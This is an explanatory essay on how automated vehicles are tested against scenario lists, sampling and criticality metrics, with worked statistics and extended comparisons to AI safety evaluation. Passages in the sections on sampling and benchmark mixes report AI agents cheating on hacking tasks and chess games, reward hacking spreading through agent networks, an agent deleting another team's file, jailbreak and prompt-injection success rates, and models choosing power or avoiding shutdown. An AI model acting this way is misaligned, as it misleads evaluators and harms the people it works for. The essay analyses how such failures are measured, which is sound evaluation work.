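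*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) limits its domain to the approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route, and valet parking, in which the car parks itself. It distinguishes nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and not critical, from critical scenarios and from failures of the vehicle's own components. Critical scenarios include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". The classification therefore includes unexpected conditions, but somebody still has to think of what those conditions might be.

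The regulation's list isn't meant to be exhaustive. A UK Government summary describes the tests as including "a minimum set of traffic scenarios". Manufacturers must also document that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and report on its performance in use. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), follows the same approach for valet parking at up to 30 km/h. It lists basic test cases, manufacturers select the ones relevant to their domain, and the approval authority may demand more.

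One of these test cases places an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve on a ramp. The object is the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. If a system could not detect a crawling toddler, the test could use a larger dummy, and the car could pass at every location. The basic tests could therefore omit the toddler, even though the amendment separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

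### When the world changes

Condition G3 accounts for the list of scenarios going out of date. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules and changes in how people drive once automated cars are on the road. They conclude that developers have to monitor vehicles throughout the vehicles' lives and keep updating the scenarios.

A list of scenarios can cover a situation for one car but miss what happens when many cars face it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for help at once that some had to wait. A list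 with an entry for one car at one dark traffic light would have counted this situation as covered, but it would have missed the problem of a whole fleet sharing one team of remote staff, which does not arise with human drivers.

### A general-purpose model has no motorway

A list of scenarios can only be shown to be complete for a defined domain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that general-purpose models have no such domain. A risk assessment identifies the harm a system could cause under stated conditions. If anyone may use a model for any purpose, it has too many applications, and therefore too many risks, for the assessment to be tractable. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have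 no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

Khlaaf's remedy is to define a domain for each application. The definition would cover the field of use, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that might suffer discrimination and the assets at stake. Developers would then assess the risks of each intended use separately, even where the same risk recurs, because its causes and consequences may differ.

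Declaring a domain limits the list of scenarios better for accidents than for misuse. Under the EU amendment, a valet-parking system must check that the conditions of its domain hold before it takes control. A chatbot sold for homework help receives whatever its users type, and that label doesn't remove information about bacteria from the model. A declared domain limits misuse only if safeguards enforce it, so evaluators would have to test those safeguards against people trying to get around them. ISO 34502 doesn't cover such tests, because its scope, as reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, excludes misuse and cybersecurity.

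A stronger reply to Khlaaf is that misuse evaluators can start from one severe harm and list the ways of causing it, rather than listing everything people might do with a model. The biothreat framework does this with its categories and tasks. The task is then bounded, but the conclusion is narrower. A good result would show that a model gives little help with the listed parts of a bacterial attack, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe in general.

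Even this smaller list has omissions that need justifying under SE4. Ackerman and colleagues removed questions about terrorism in general because they would fit better in another benchmark, which is a good reason if somebody runs that benchmark. They left out viruses, automated laboratories and specialised AI tools for designing proteins because the project was a pilot, which explains the gaps but isn't evidence that they are harmless.

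Ackerman and colleagues also acknowledge that "novel, outside the box approaches are always possible" and that attackers may be more motivated than researchers to find them. They therefore recommend combining benchmarks with red teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for weaknesses. On the road, a situation missing from the list turns up by chance, so a very rare one does limited harm. An attacker who discovers a gap can use it deliberately and repeatedly, so its past frequency is a poor guide to the risk.

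### Incident reports in place of traffic data

Evaluators could use reports of actual misuse to find scenarios they have missed, much as the Japanese carmakers use accident data. One well-documented incident that fits no scenario on the list is enough to prove the list incomplete. But to argue that nothing is missing, evaluators would need something closer to the highD recordings, which include ordinary traffic as well as dangerous moments.

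Incident reports do not meet the conditions of the coupon-collector method. They contain only the cases that somebody detected and disclosed, and successful attackers try to avoid detection. The cases are not independent, because attackers copy methods that work. The probabilities also change, since attackers are likely to switch to another method once developers block the one they were using. There are also very few cases of biological attacks.

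A developer's records of conversations with its model come closer to traffic data, because they include harmless use and allow the developer to calculate frequencies. But somebody has to recognise which conversations belong to an attack, and Ackerman and colleagues note that an unskilled attacker's questions may be very similar, or even identical, to a harmless beginner's. The records also leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

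Suppose a developer classified a random sample of a million conversations perfectly and found no new type of misuse. By the calculation above, the developer could rule out, with 95% confidence, only types more common than about 3 in a million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a type the sample missed could still appear in about 300 conversations daily.

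## Choosing test cases by sampling

One way to choose concrete scenarios from a logical one is sampling, in which testers pick values by a rule that they fix beforehand, such as an even grid over the parameter space or random draws from a probability distribution. They then generalise from the sample to the whole logical scenario with this argument:

1. The parameters capture everything that affects the outcome.
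2. Their ranges and distributions match real traffic.
3. The system behaves between the tested points much as it does at them.
4. The sample is large enough.
5. The failure rate in the tests is therefore a good estimate of the real one.

The conclusion applies only to the logical scenario the testers sampled. More runs do not extend it to kinds of situations missing from the list of scenarios.

### What the parameters and distributions leave out

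In their 2020 review of scenario-based testing, Neurohr and colleagues point out that a search for dangerous cases can find only dangers that the parameters influence and the simulator computes correctly. Random sampling has the same limit. If a cut-in scenario has no parameter for the height of the sun, a million runs will all have the same light, and the measured failure rate will be correct for that light at best.

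The distributions usually come from simulated traffic or traffic recorded at particular places. Suppose a car crashes in half of all cut-ins that leave it a gap of less than 5 m, and in no others. On a quiet motorway where 1 cut-in in 1,000 is that tight, it crashes in 0.05% of cut-ins. On a busy motorway where 1 in 100 is that tight, it crashes in 0.5%. Sampling more test cases from the quiet motorway's distribution would only make the testers more confident of the 0.05% figure.

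Testers have to account for correlations, as with lane width and curve radius. If 1 cut-in in 100 is that tight and 1 in 100 happens on ice, testers who draw the two independently will get a cut-in with both about once in 10,000 runs. On real roads the combination is rarer if drivers leave more room on ice, and more common if cars slide into the gap.

### Grids and smoothness

Ten values for each of eight parameters give a grid of 10⁸ points. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need about 32 years, and a thousand computers about 12 days. The grid would still be coarse. In Hungar's cut-in, the approaching car is between 1 and 45 m/s faster than the tested car, so ten evenly spaced values would be 4.9 m/s (almost 18 km/h) apart. Doubling the number of values for every parameter would make the grid 2⁸ = 256 times as large.

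Under condition TD1, testers must show that replacing continuous ranges with a finite set of values does not eliminate valuable tests. Neurohr and colleagues note that a very fine grid can produce many redundant tests, but that any grid leaves gaps where a safety violation can go unnoticed. The gaps become more serious with each additional parameter. If failures occupy a randomly placed block half a grid step wide in every parameter, the chance that a grid point falls inside it is 50% with one parameter. With eight parameters, all eight values must fall inside the block, so the chance drops to 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

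Engineers draw conclusions about the gaps between tested values by assuming smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the result. A verdict of pass or fail can't change slightly, so they apply the assumption to a measurement, such as the smallest distance between the two cars. Suppose they know that this distance changes by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s change in speed, with everything else fixed. They test at steps of 5 m/s, and the cars stay at least 2 m apart in every test. Every untested speed in the range is within 2.5 m/s of a tested one, so the smallest distance there is at least 2 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m.

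This reasoning fails if the figure of 0.5 m is wrong. Condition G2 therefore requires engineers to provide evidence of smoothness wherever they rely on it. Such evidence is difficult to provide for automated cars, because the machine-learning software that interprets their sensor data can misclassify an object after a tiny change in the input. If the software recognises a van from one angle but misses it from a slightly different one, the smallest distance can jump from 2 m to zero.

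Testers who draw values at random can estimate a failure rate without relying on smoothness. If the distribution is right, failures turn up in a large sample about as often as on the road, even if they lie in isolated pockets of the parameter space. The testers need smoothness only if they also want to say which untested cases are safe. The argument at the start of this section therefore depends heavily on smoothness for a grid, but on the distribution for a random sample.

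Random draws also make better use of the runs when only some parameters matter. Suppose the gap and the difference in speed alone decide whether the car crashes. The grid of 10⁸ points contains only 100 combinations of these two values, each repeated a million times, while 10,000 random draws contain 10,000 combinations.

The drawback of random sampling is that most draws are ordinary scenarios. According to Neurohr and colleagues, testers who sample values by their real-world frequency assume that more probable scenarios matter more for the safety argument. But an unlikely combination can be critical, and testers who cut off the rare values at the ends of each distribution may discard it before the first run.

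### How many runs are enough

Condition TE2 requires sound statistics for any claim about a whole class of scenarios. The simplest case is a sample without a failure. If *N* independent runs produce none, solving Kalra and Paddock's formula for the failure rate instead of the distance gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. One failure in *N* runs raises the limit to about 4.7/*N*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*N*.

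The rule requires a fresh sample. If engineers find four failures in 3,000 runs, correct the software and repeat the same runs, a clean result shows only that they fixed those four cases. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, they need 3,000 newly sampled runs with no failures.

Measuring a small failure rate takes many more runs than putting an upper bound on it. The observed rate in *N* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing this by *p* gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(*pN*) for small *p*. For a relative error of 10%, *pN* must be 100, so the testers have to observe about a hundred failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, that takes about a million runs. The RAND analysts needed about 96 deaths for a similar reason.

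Two systems with the same success ratio can differ greatly in the harm they cause, even if the ratio is measured precisely, because a scratched bumper and a fatal collision each count as one failure. Neurohr and colleagues consider a simple success ratio adequate for comfort functions but doubt that it suits safety goals.

### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of runs by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of the parameter values *x* in real traffic, and let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails at *x* and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is

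*p* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*.

The testers draw from a different density *q*(*x*), which favours dangerous values. Multiplying and dividing by *q* leaves the integral unchanged:

*p* = ∫ *I*(*x*) [*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*.

The right-hand side is the average of *I*(*x*) *w*(*x*) over draws from *q*, with the weight *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The testers therefore add up the weights of the failures they observe and divide by the number of runs. If a case comes up a thousand times as often in the tests as in traffic, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. *q* must be above zero wherever a failure is possible in real traffic, or the estimate will miss part of the failure rate.

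Suppose the failure rate is again 10⁻⁴ and the new sampler produces a failure in a tenth of its runs. If all failures have the same weight, that weight must be 0.001, because 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴. The only uncertainty is then the number of runs that fail. When a tenth of runs fail, the relative standard error is √(0.9/(0.1*N*)) = 3/√*N*, which falls to 10% at *N* = 900. The testers therefore need 900 runs instead of a million, about 1,100 times fewer.

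Real weights vary, and a sampler that rarely produces one kind of failure can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose half the real failures involve cars that cut in and half involve motorcycles, so each kind has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The sampler produces a car failure in a tenth of its runs but a motorcycle failure only once in 100,000. In 900 runs, the testers will most likely see about 90 car failures, each with a weight of 0.0005, and no motorcycle failure. Their estimate is 90 × 0.0005/900 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true rate. The standard error they calculate is still about 10%, so nothing in the results shows that the estimate leaves out motorcycle failures.

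Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They started from data on ordinary driving and trained the vehicles around the tested car to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Because most moments on the road are harmless, they kept only the critical ones in the training data. They then drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But the importance-sampling weights depend on the model of ordinary driving, so any error in that model carries over into the estimated crash rate.

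### An attacker does not draw at random

Misuse has no stable distribution of cases for evaluators to sample from, because attackers can look for a request that works and then reuse it.

Some risk analysts estimate how often attacks will happen instead of measuring it. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes models for nine cyber risk scenarios, which the analysts selected with the help of four cybersecurity experts. Each model multiplies the frequency of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per successful attack. The frequency is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each one makes, so the analysts can distinguish an AI system that brings in new attackers from one that lets existing attackers try more often. The estimate doesn't show how attackers will word their requests, which an evaluator needs to know to draw a representative sample of prompts.

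Attackers can also retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, gives realistic values for *p*. In a competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, people tried to make AI models break their safety rules, and 2.8% of their 5.7 million messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. The table applies the formula to these rates.

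| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 3% | 7% | 26% |
| 2.8% (average) | 25% | 51% | 94% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 70% | 95% | more than 99.9% |

The competition results show that attempts are not independent. The 4,508 participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent a few hundred would almost certainly have succeeded, but only 1,179 participants (26%) ever did. Some probably gave up after a few messages, and some people, methods and targets probably had much higher success rates than others. The formula therefore overstates a typical participant's chance of success and understates a skilled participant's.

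A success rate means little without the number of attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about the tracker, reports a figure of 94.3% over 15 attempts for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on a different test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. The figure is presumably the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts succeeds, since 14 successes out of 15 would be 93.3%. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce it.

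Retrying helps an attacker more if they can recognise a success. A hacker can run the model's code and see at once whether it works. A beginner who asks a hundred times how to grow a bacterium may get one correct answer among many wrong ones and have no way to pick it out. The best of many attempts therefore matters more than the average for the hacker, but the beginner also needs the average answer to be good.

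### Small changes in wording

Smoothness requires a measure of how close two inputs are. Engineers can say that 2,000 m is closer to 1,900 m than to 1,000 m, but evaluators have no agreed measure for prompts. A model may interpret two prompts quite differently even if they differ by only one sentence.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how changing the wording of a prompt affects cheating. It gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three versions of the prompt, for a total of 1,518 runs. Some models cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. On average, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the original prompt and 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

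With the prompt, cheating rose in four models and fell in others, which the average does not show. The increases may partly be chance. Each combination of model, task and prompt was run only once, so a single additional cheat raises a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points. The kind of cheating also shifted, from internet searches towards probing the test system. An evaluator who had tested only the original prompt could not have predicted the new rate or method.

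*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Minh Hoang, 2026) reports an even sharper change. OpenAI's Astra model was told in the prompt that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", and the environment contained a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games. When Minh Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games, and lost.

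With only five runs (*N* = 5), the approximation 3/*N* gives an upper limit of 60% and the exact formula gives 45%, so Astra might still use the engine in almost half of all such games. But by the same reasoning, 20 out of 20 implies a rate of at least 86% under the original prompt, so the change is real. It isn't clear that this change violates smoothness, though, because the definition settled what counted as cheating, which altered the prompt's meaning a lot even if it altered the wording only a little. Evaluators who want to generalise from one prompt to nearby ones first have to decide whether to measure distance by wording or by meaning.

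### Runs that affect each other and failures that nobody sees

The 3/*N* rule assumes that one run does not influence another. This is true of simulated drives if each starts afresh, but not of AI agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of them in networks of 256. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

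If evaluators observe ten such networks, 2,560 agents in all, and find no cheating, they can put an upper bound of about 0.12% on the rate at which an agent starts to cheat unprompted, assuming these first cheats are independent. At that rate, a network of 256 agents would still have a 26% chance of containing at least one cheat, which could then spread to neighbouring agents. To show that fewer than 1 network in 1,000 will have such an outbreak, evaluators need to observe about 3,000 networks without one, because each network counts as a single run.

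The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. A simulator can record every collision, but cheating by an AI agent may be hard to find in a long transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search its evaluation transcripts for cheating and checked this monitor against examples that people had identified. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the cheating rates as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches a share *s* of the failures and detects none in *N* runs, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/(*sN*). With a monitor that catches 80% of failures, 3,000 runs without a detected failure give an upper limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

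### Forecasting rare outputs

AI services answer billions of requests a day, so a dangerous answer that never appears in an evaluation of a few thousand prompts may still occur often in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such answers from small tests in which none had occurred.

Their method relies on the randomness of a model's output. One answer to a prompt shows only whether the model gave dangerous information that time. By sampling many answers to the same prompt, evaluators can estimate its elicitation probability, the share of answers that contain the dangerous information. A prompt that the model refuses in every ordinary test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. This probability measures on a continuous scale how close a prompt is to eliciting the information, much as the smallest distance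 between two cars measures how close a test came to a crash.

Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in *n* reaches. Using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, Jones and colleagues assume that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

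| One prompt in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or 6.5% | Forecast |

The numbers in the table are invented, and the real method fits a line to the ten highest measurements, not to two as in the table. To test the method, the researchers had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence, or of a keyword in it.

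The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the measurements. If both figures for the new method cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of a thousand on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%.

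In a more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained the keyword. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 prompts and sampled 100 or 500 answers to each, at least a million in total. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the most dangerous prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The researchers suggest reducing the number of answers needed by using importance sampling and by stopping early on prompts unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

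The same measurements give the chance that at least one of *n* different prompts works when a user tries each of them once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each prompt. The result can be close to 1 even if every *p* is tiny. With 500,000 prompts that each work once in 100,000 attempts, it is 99.3%. Evaluators who looked only for a prompt that works reliably would find none and miss this risk.

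The researchers also forecast misaligned actions in ordinary use, where no one is trying to cause harm. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a task such as medical advice or sales. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with options such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. A choice between two options is far easier to measure than a long answer or a series of actions, and a model may behave differently when it writes freely.

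Jones and colleagues describe Wu and Hilton (2024) as the earlier work closest to theirs. It predicted how often a model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) in response to prompts from an artificial distribution. Jones and colleagues' 2025 method extends such forecasts to whole kinds of behaviour, but only where use involves up to a thousand times as many requests as testing. They expect it to work at larger scales too, but couldn't check this against billions of real requests.

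All these forecasts assume that prompts in testing and in deployment come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers did not learn from the model's refusals, and the researchers acknowledge that real ones may. The forecasts therefore remove the need to assume that the sample is large enough, but they still depend on the distribution being right.

### How the mix of scenarios changes the rate

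Benchmarks also contain a distribution, even if nobody chose it, because averaging over test scenarios gives each one a weight. Those weights may have little to do with how people use the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and calls for robust probabilistic metrics and a better connection between what benchmarks measure and the world.

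Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks and reports the mean of 25 scenarios, so each scenario has a weight of 4%. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The published rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A different mix of tasks could change which of two models cheats more often. For example, model A might cheat every time it has to free up space and never otherwise, while model B cheats in 8% of runs whatever the task. Model A would then cheat more often than model B only if more than 8% of runs required freeing up space.

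| Share of tasks that involve freeing up space | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (one scenario in 25) | 4% | 8% |
| 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 8% |

A company whose agents spend a fifth of their time managing storage should prefer B, even though A looks twice as safe on the benchmark.

The largest differences in the tracker are harder to attribute to the choice of scenarios. If a model's average over 25 scenarios is 0.8%, it can't have cheated in more than about 20% of the runs of any one scenario, because 25 × 0.8% = 20%. A model with an average of 62.8% must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore rank ahead under most mixes of these scenarios. Smaller differences are much less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose average is 4.1%. The 25 scenarios also share 11 environments, so a model that finds a loophole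 in one scenario may be able to use it in another.

For ordinary use, developers can measure the mix of tasks from their conversation records. They can draw test prompts from these records or weight existing scenarios by how often each kind of task occurs. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest a small trial release where no such records exist. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, so developers can forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk and correct the forecast as new requests arrive.

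This reply answers much of the objection for accidents. Users who ask an agent to free up space aren't trying to make it delete a colleague's file, so last month's records are a reasonable guide to how often the situation will arise next month, at least until a more capable model leads people to give it different work. The records are a weaker guide for misuse because they show only what attackers tried against last month's safeguards.

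## Choosing test cases by criticality

Testers can search a logical scenario for the cases that come closest to a crash, instead of sampling it. For this they need a criticality metric, a number that measures how close a scenario came to harm. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) reviews dozens of them. The best known is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both carried on as predicted. When one car approaches another from behind and both hold a constant speed, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives 2 seconds.

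A threshold turns the number into a verdict. Neurohr and colleagues write *S*(*C*) for the simulator's record of a concrete scenario *C*, and κ for a metric that converts this record into a value between 0 and 1. With a threshold *c*, the critical part of the parameter space of a logical scenario *L* is

{*C* in *L* : κ(*S*(*C*)) ≥ *c*}.

Smaller values of time to collision are worse, so testers might call a scenario critical if the value ever falls to 2 seconds or less. That rule would include a run that reaches 1.9 seconds for an instant but exclude one that stays at 2.1 seconds for half a minute. Other metrics add up the time spent below the threshold, or also count how far below it the value fell. Westhofen and colleagues think nobody can yet say which way of summarising a run is best.

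### Criticality, severity, probability and difficulty

In their review, Westhofen and colleagues define criticality as the combined risk for everyone involved if the situation continues, a definition they take from a 2021 analysis by Neurohr and colleagues. A metric usually captures only one aspect of that risk. In the table below, time to collision is the same in every row. The braking column shows the constant deceleration that would just prevent a crash, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. The last column estimates the chance that a collision is fatal, using the review's formula (Δ*v*/31.74)⁴, where Δ*v* is the change in a car's speed in m/s. For two cars of equal weight, Δ*v* is half the closing speed.

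| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed | Chance of a death if nobody brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 0.125 m/s² | Practically zero |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.06% |
| 60 m | 30 m/s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² | 5% |

The top row describes a parking bump that light braking prevents, while the bottom row describes a situation that may be fatal without an emergency stop. Severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, therefore needs to be measured separately.

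Criticality is also separate from probability. A wrong-way driver on a motorway is highly critical but rare, while cars often follow each other too closely. A metric that identifies the wrong-way driver as critical does not measure how often vehicles are exposed to one.

Difficulty depends on the system under test. If low sun blinds a car's camera, a 20 m gap may be hard for that car but easy for one that also has radar, even though the time to collision at the start of the scenario is 2 seconds for both.

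### Two situations that time to collision misjudges

Suppose a car follows another 5 m behind, both at 130 km/h. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. If the leading car brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard 0.75 seconds later, they collide about 1.3 seconds after the leading car starts braking. Time headway, the time the follower needs to reach the leading car's present position, is 0.14 seconds, which indicates the danger before either car brakes.

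At junctions, the error comes from treating cars as points. If two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s, with their centres 20 m and 22 m from the point where their paths meet, the centres reach that point after 2 and 2.2 seconds. The centres never coincide, so a simple calculation again returns infinity, although real cars, which are more than 4 m long, would crash. Westhofen and colleagues describe this weakness and recommend using several metrics together. A metric that compares arrival times would give 0.2 seconds and reveal the problem.

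### Does passing the critical cases prove enough?

Most situations on the road are harmless, so engineers learn little from testing them. This method uses a criticality metric to identify the dangerous ones and a search to find them all. A car that passes in those situations has passed the tests that matter, which is much stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary drives could provide.

Most driving is harmless with a person at the wheel, but software can fail in situations that no person would find difficult. A car that brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road never comes close to another vehicle, so no metric based on distance will flag the run. The same fault could cause a crash if another vehicle were following.

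Condition TD2 in Neurohr and colleagues' list requires testers to validate the metric, which means checking that it finds the dangerous situations. Sensitivity is the share of truly critical scenarios that the metric flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scenarios are truly critical, and that a metric has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90 critical scenarios and 495 harmless ones. The testers then run 585 scenarios instead of 10,000, but the 9,415 they never run include 10 critical ones, and even a perfect score on the 585 is no evidence about those 10.

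Testers could raise the sensitivity to 100% with a metric that assumes the worst about everyone's movements. One such metric, worst time to collision, considers every path open to each vehicle. It misses very little, but it also flags many harmless scenarios, so testers can skip fewer of them. Measuring sensitivity also requires knowing which scenarios are truly critical, and if testers had a reliable way to know that, they could use it instead of the metric.

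Condition TD3 requires a suitable threshold. Neurohr and colleagues cite one proposal to have people label scenarios and then fit the threshold to their labels. The threshold then reflects what the labellers found alarming. Westhofen and colleagues add that the right value can differ between human-driven and automated cars.

Condition TD4 concerns the search. A typical program runs a scenario, changes the parameters slightly, keeps the change if the metric shows a more critical scenario, and repeats. This needs a metric that changes gradually. A record of whether a crash happened is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't show whether a change brought the scenario closer to a crash. Even with a good metric, the critical part of the parameter space may consist of separate regions, such as a tight cut-in at high speed and a slow one on a wet road, and a search that finds one region may never reach the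 other. Neurohr and colleagues suggest repeating the search from different starting points and with different step lengths.

If 5% of random starting points lead to the smaller island, 20 searches have a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 searches to bring that chance below 5%. The testers know neither this percentage nor the number of islands, so they can report how thoroughly they searched but not that they found every island. Finding them all seems the hardest of the three conditions to meet, and the claim that the search reaches all the dangerous cases is the weakest step in the argument.

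A search provides much stronger evidence when it finds a failure than when it finds none. One reproducible crash in a valid simulation shows that the car has a fault, even if the metric that led to it was poor.

### The cut-in case in UN Regulation 157

A scenario can be too critical to be a useful test. If a car cuts in 1 m ahead while going 15 m/s slower, nobody can avoid the crash, so the test can't distinguish a good system from a bad one. Regulators therefore want to know which crashes a good driver would have prevented.

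The 2023 text of UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems requires that an active system cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex covers cut-ins, cut-outs (in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle) and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. Under the annex, a collision is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would avoid it in simulation. The annex includes two models of such a driver as guidance.

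A cut-in has five main parameters. The annex also lists others that testers may add, such as the road's slope, lighting and friction. The values here are illustrative.

| Parameter | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) |
| Speed of the other car | 24 km/h (6.7 m/s), constant |
| Gap between the cars when the other car starts to move sideways | 23.75 m |
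| Sideways distance between the cars at that moment | 1.6 m (lanes 3.5 m wide, cars 1.9 m wide) |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 1 m/s |

In the Regulation's "performance model 1", the simulated driver reacts after a fixed delay. Sideways movement of up to 0.375 m from the centre of the lane counts as normal wandering. The other car exceeds this after 0.375 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 20 m and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. By then the gap is only 8.5 m and the time to collision is 0.85 seconds, below the 2-second threshold for braking. The braking force builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². Losing 10 m/s this way takes about 9.5 m, so the driver hits the other car at roughly 14 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable under this model.

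The same calculation gives the line between preventable and unpreventable for any closing speed *v*. On a dry road, the gap in metres at the moment the other car stops merely wandering must be at least

*d* = 1.45*v* + *v*²/(2 × 7.59) − 0.11.

The 1.45 seconds are the two delays plus half of the 0.6 seconds the brakes take to build up, because braking that increases evenly has almost the same effect as full braking that starts halfway through the build-up. The last term is a small correction for the same build-up. The formula holds over the range in the table.

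| Closing speed | Smallest gap at which the driver avoids a crash | Time to collision at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 8.8 m | 1.8 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 21.0 m | 2.1 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 36.5 m | 2.4 s |

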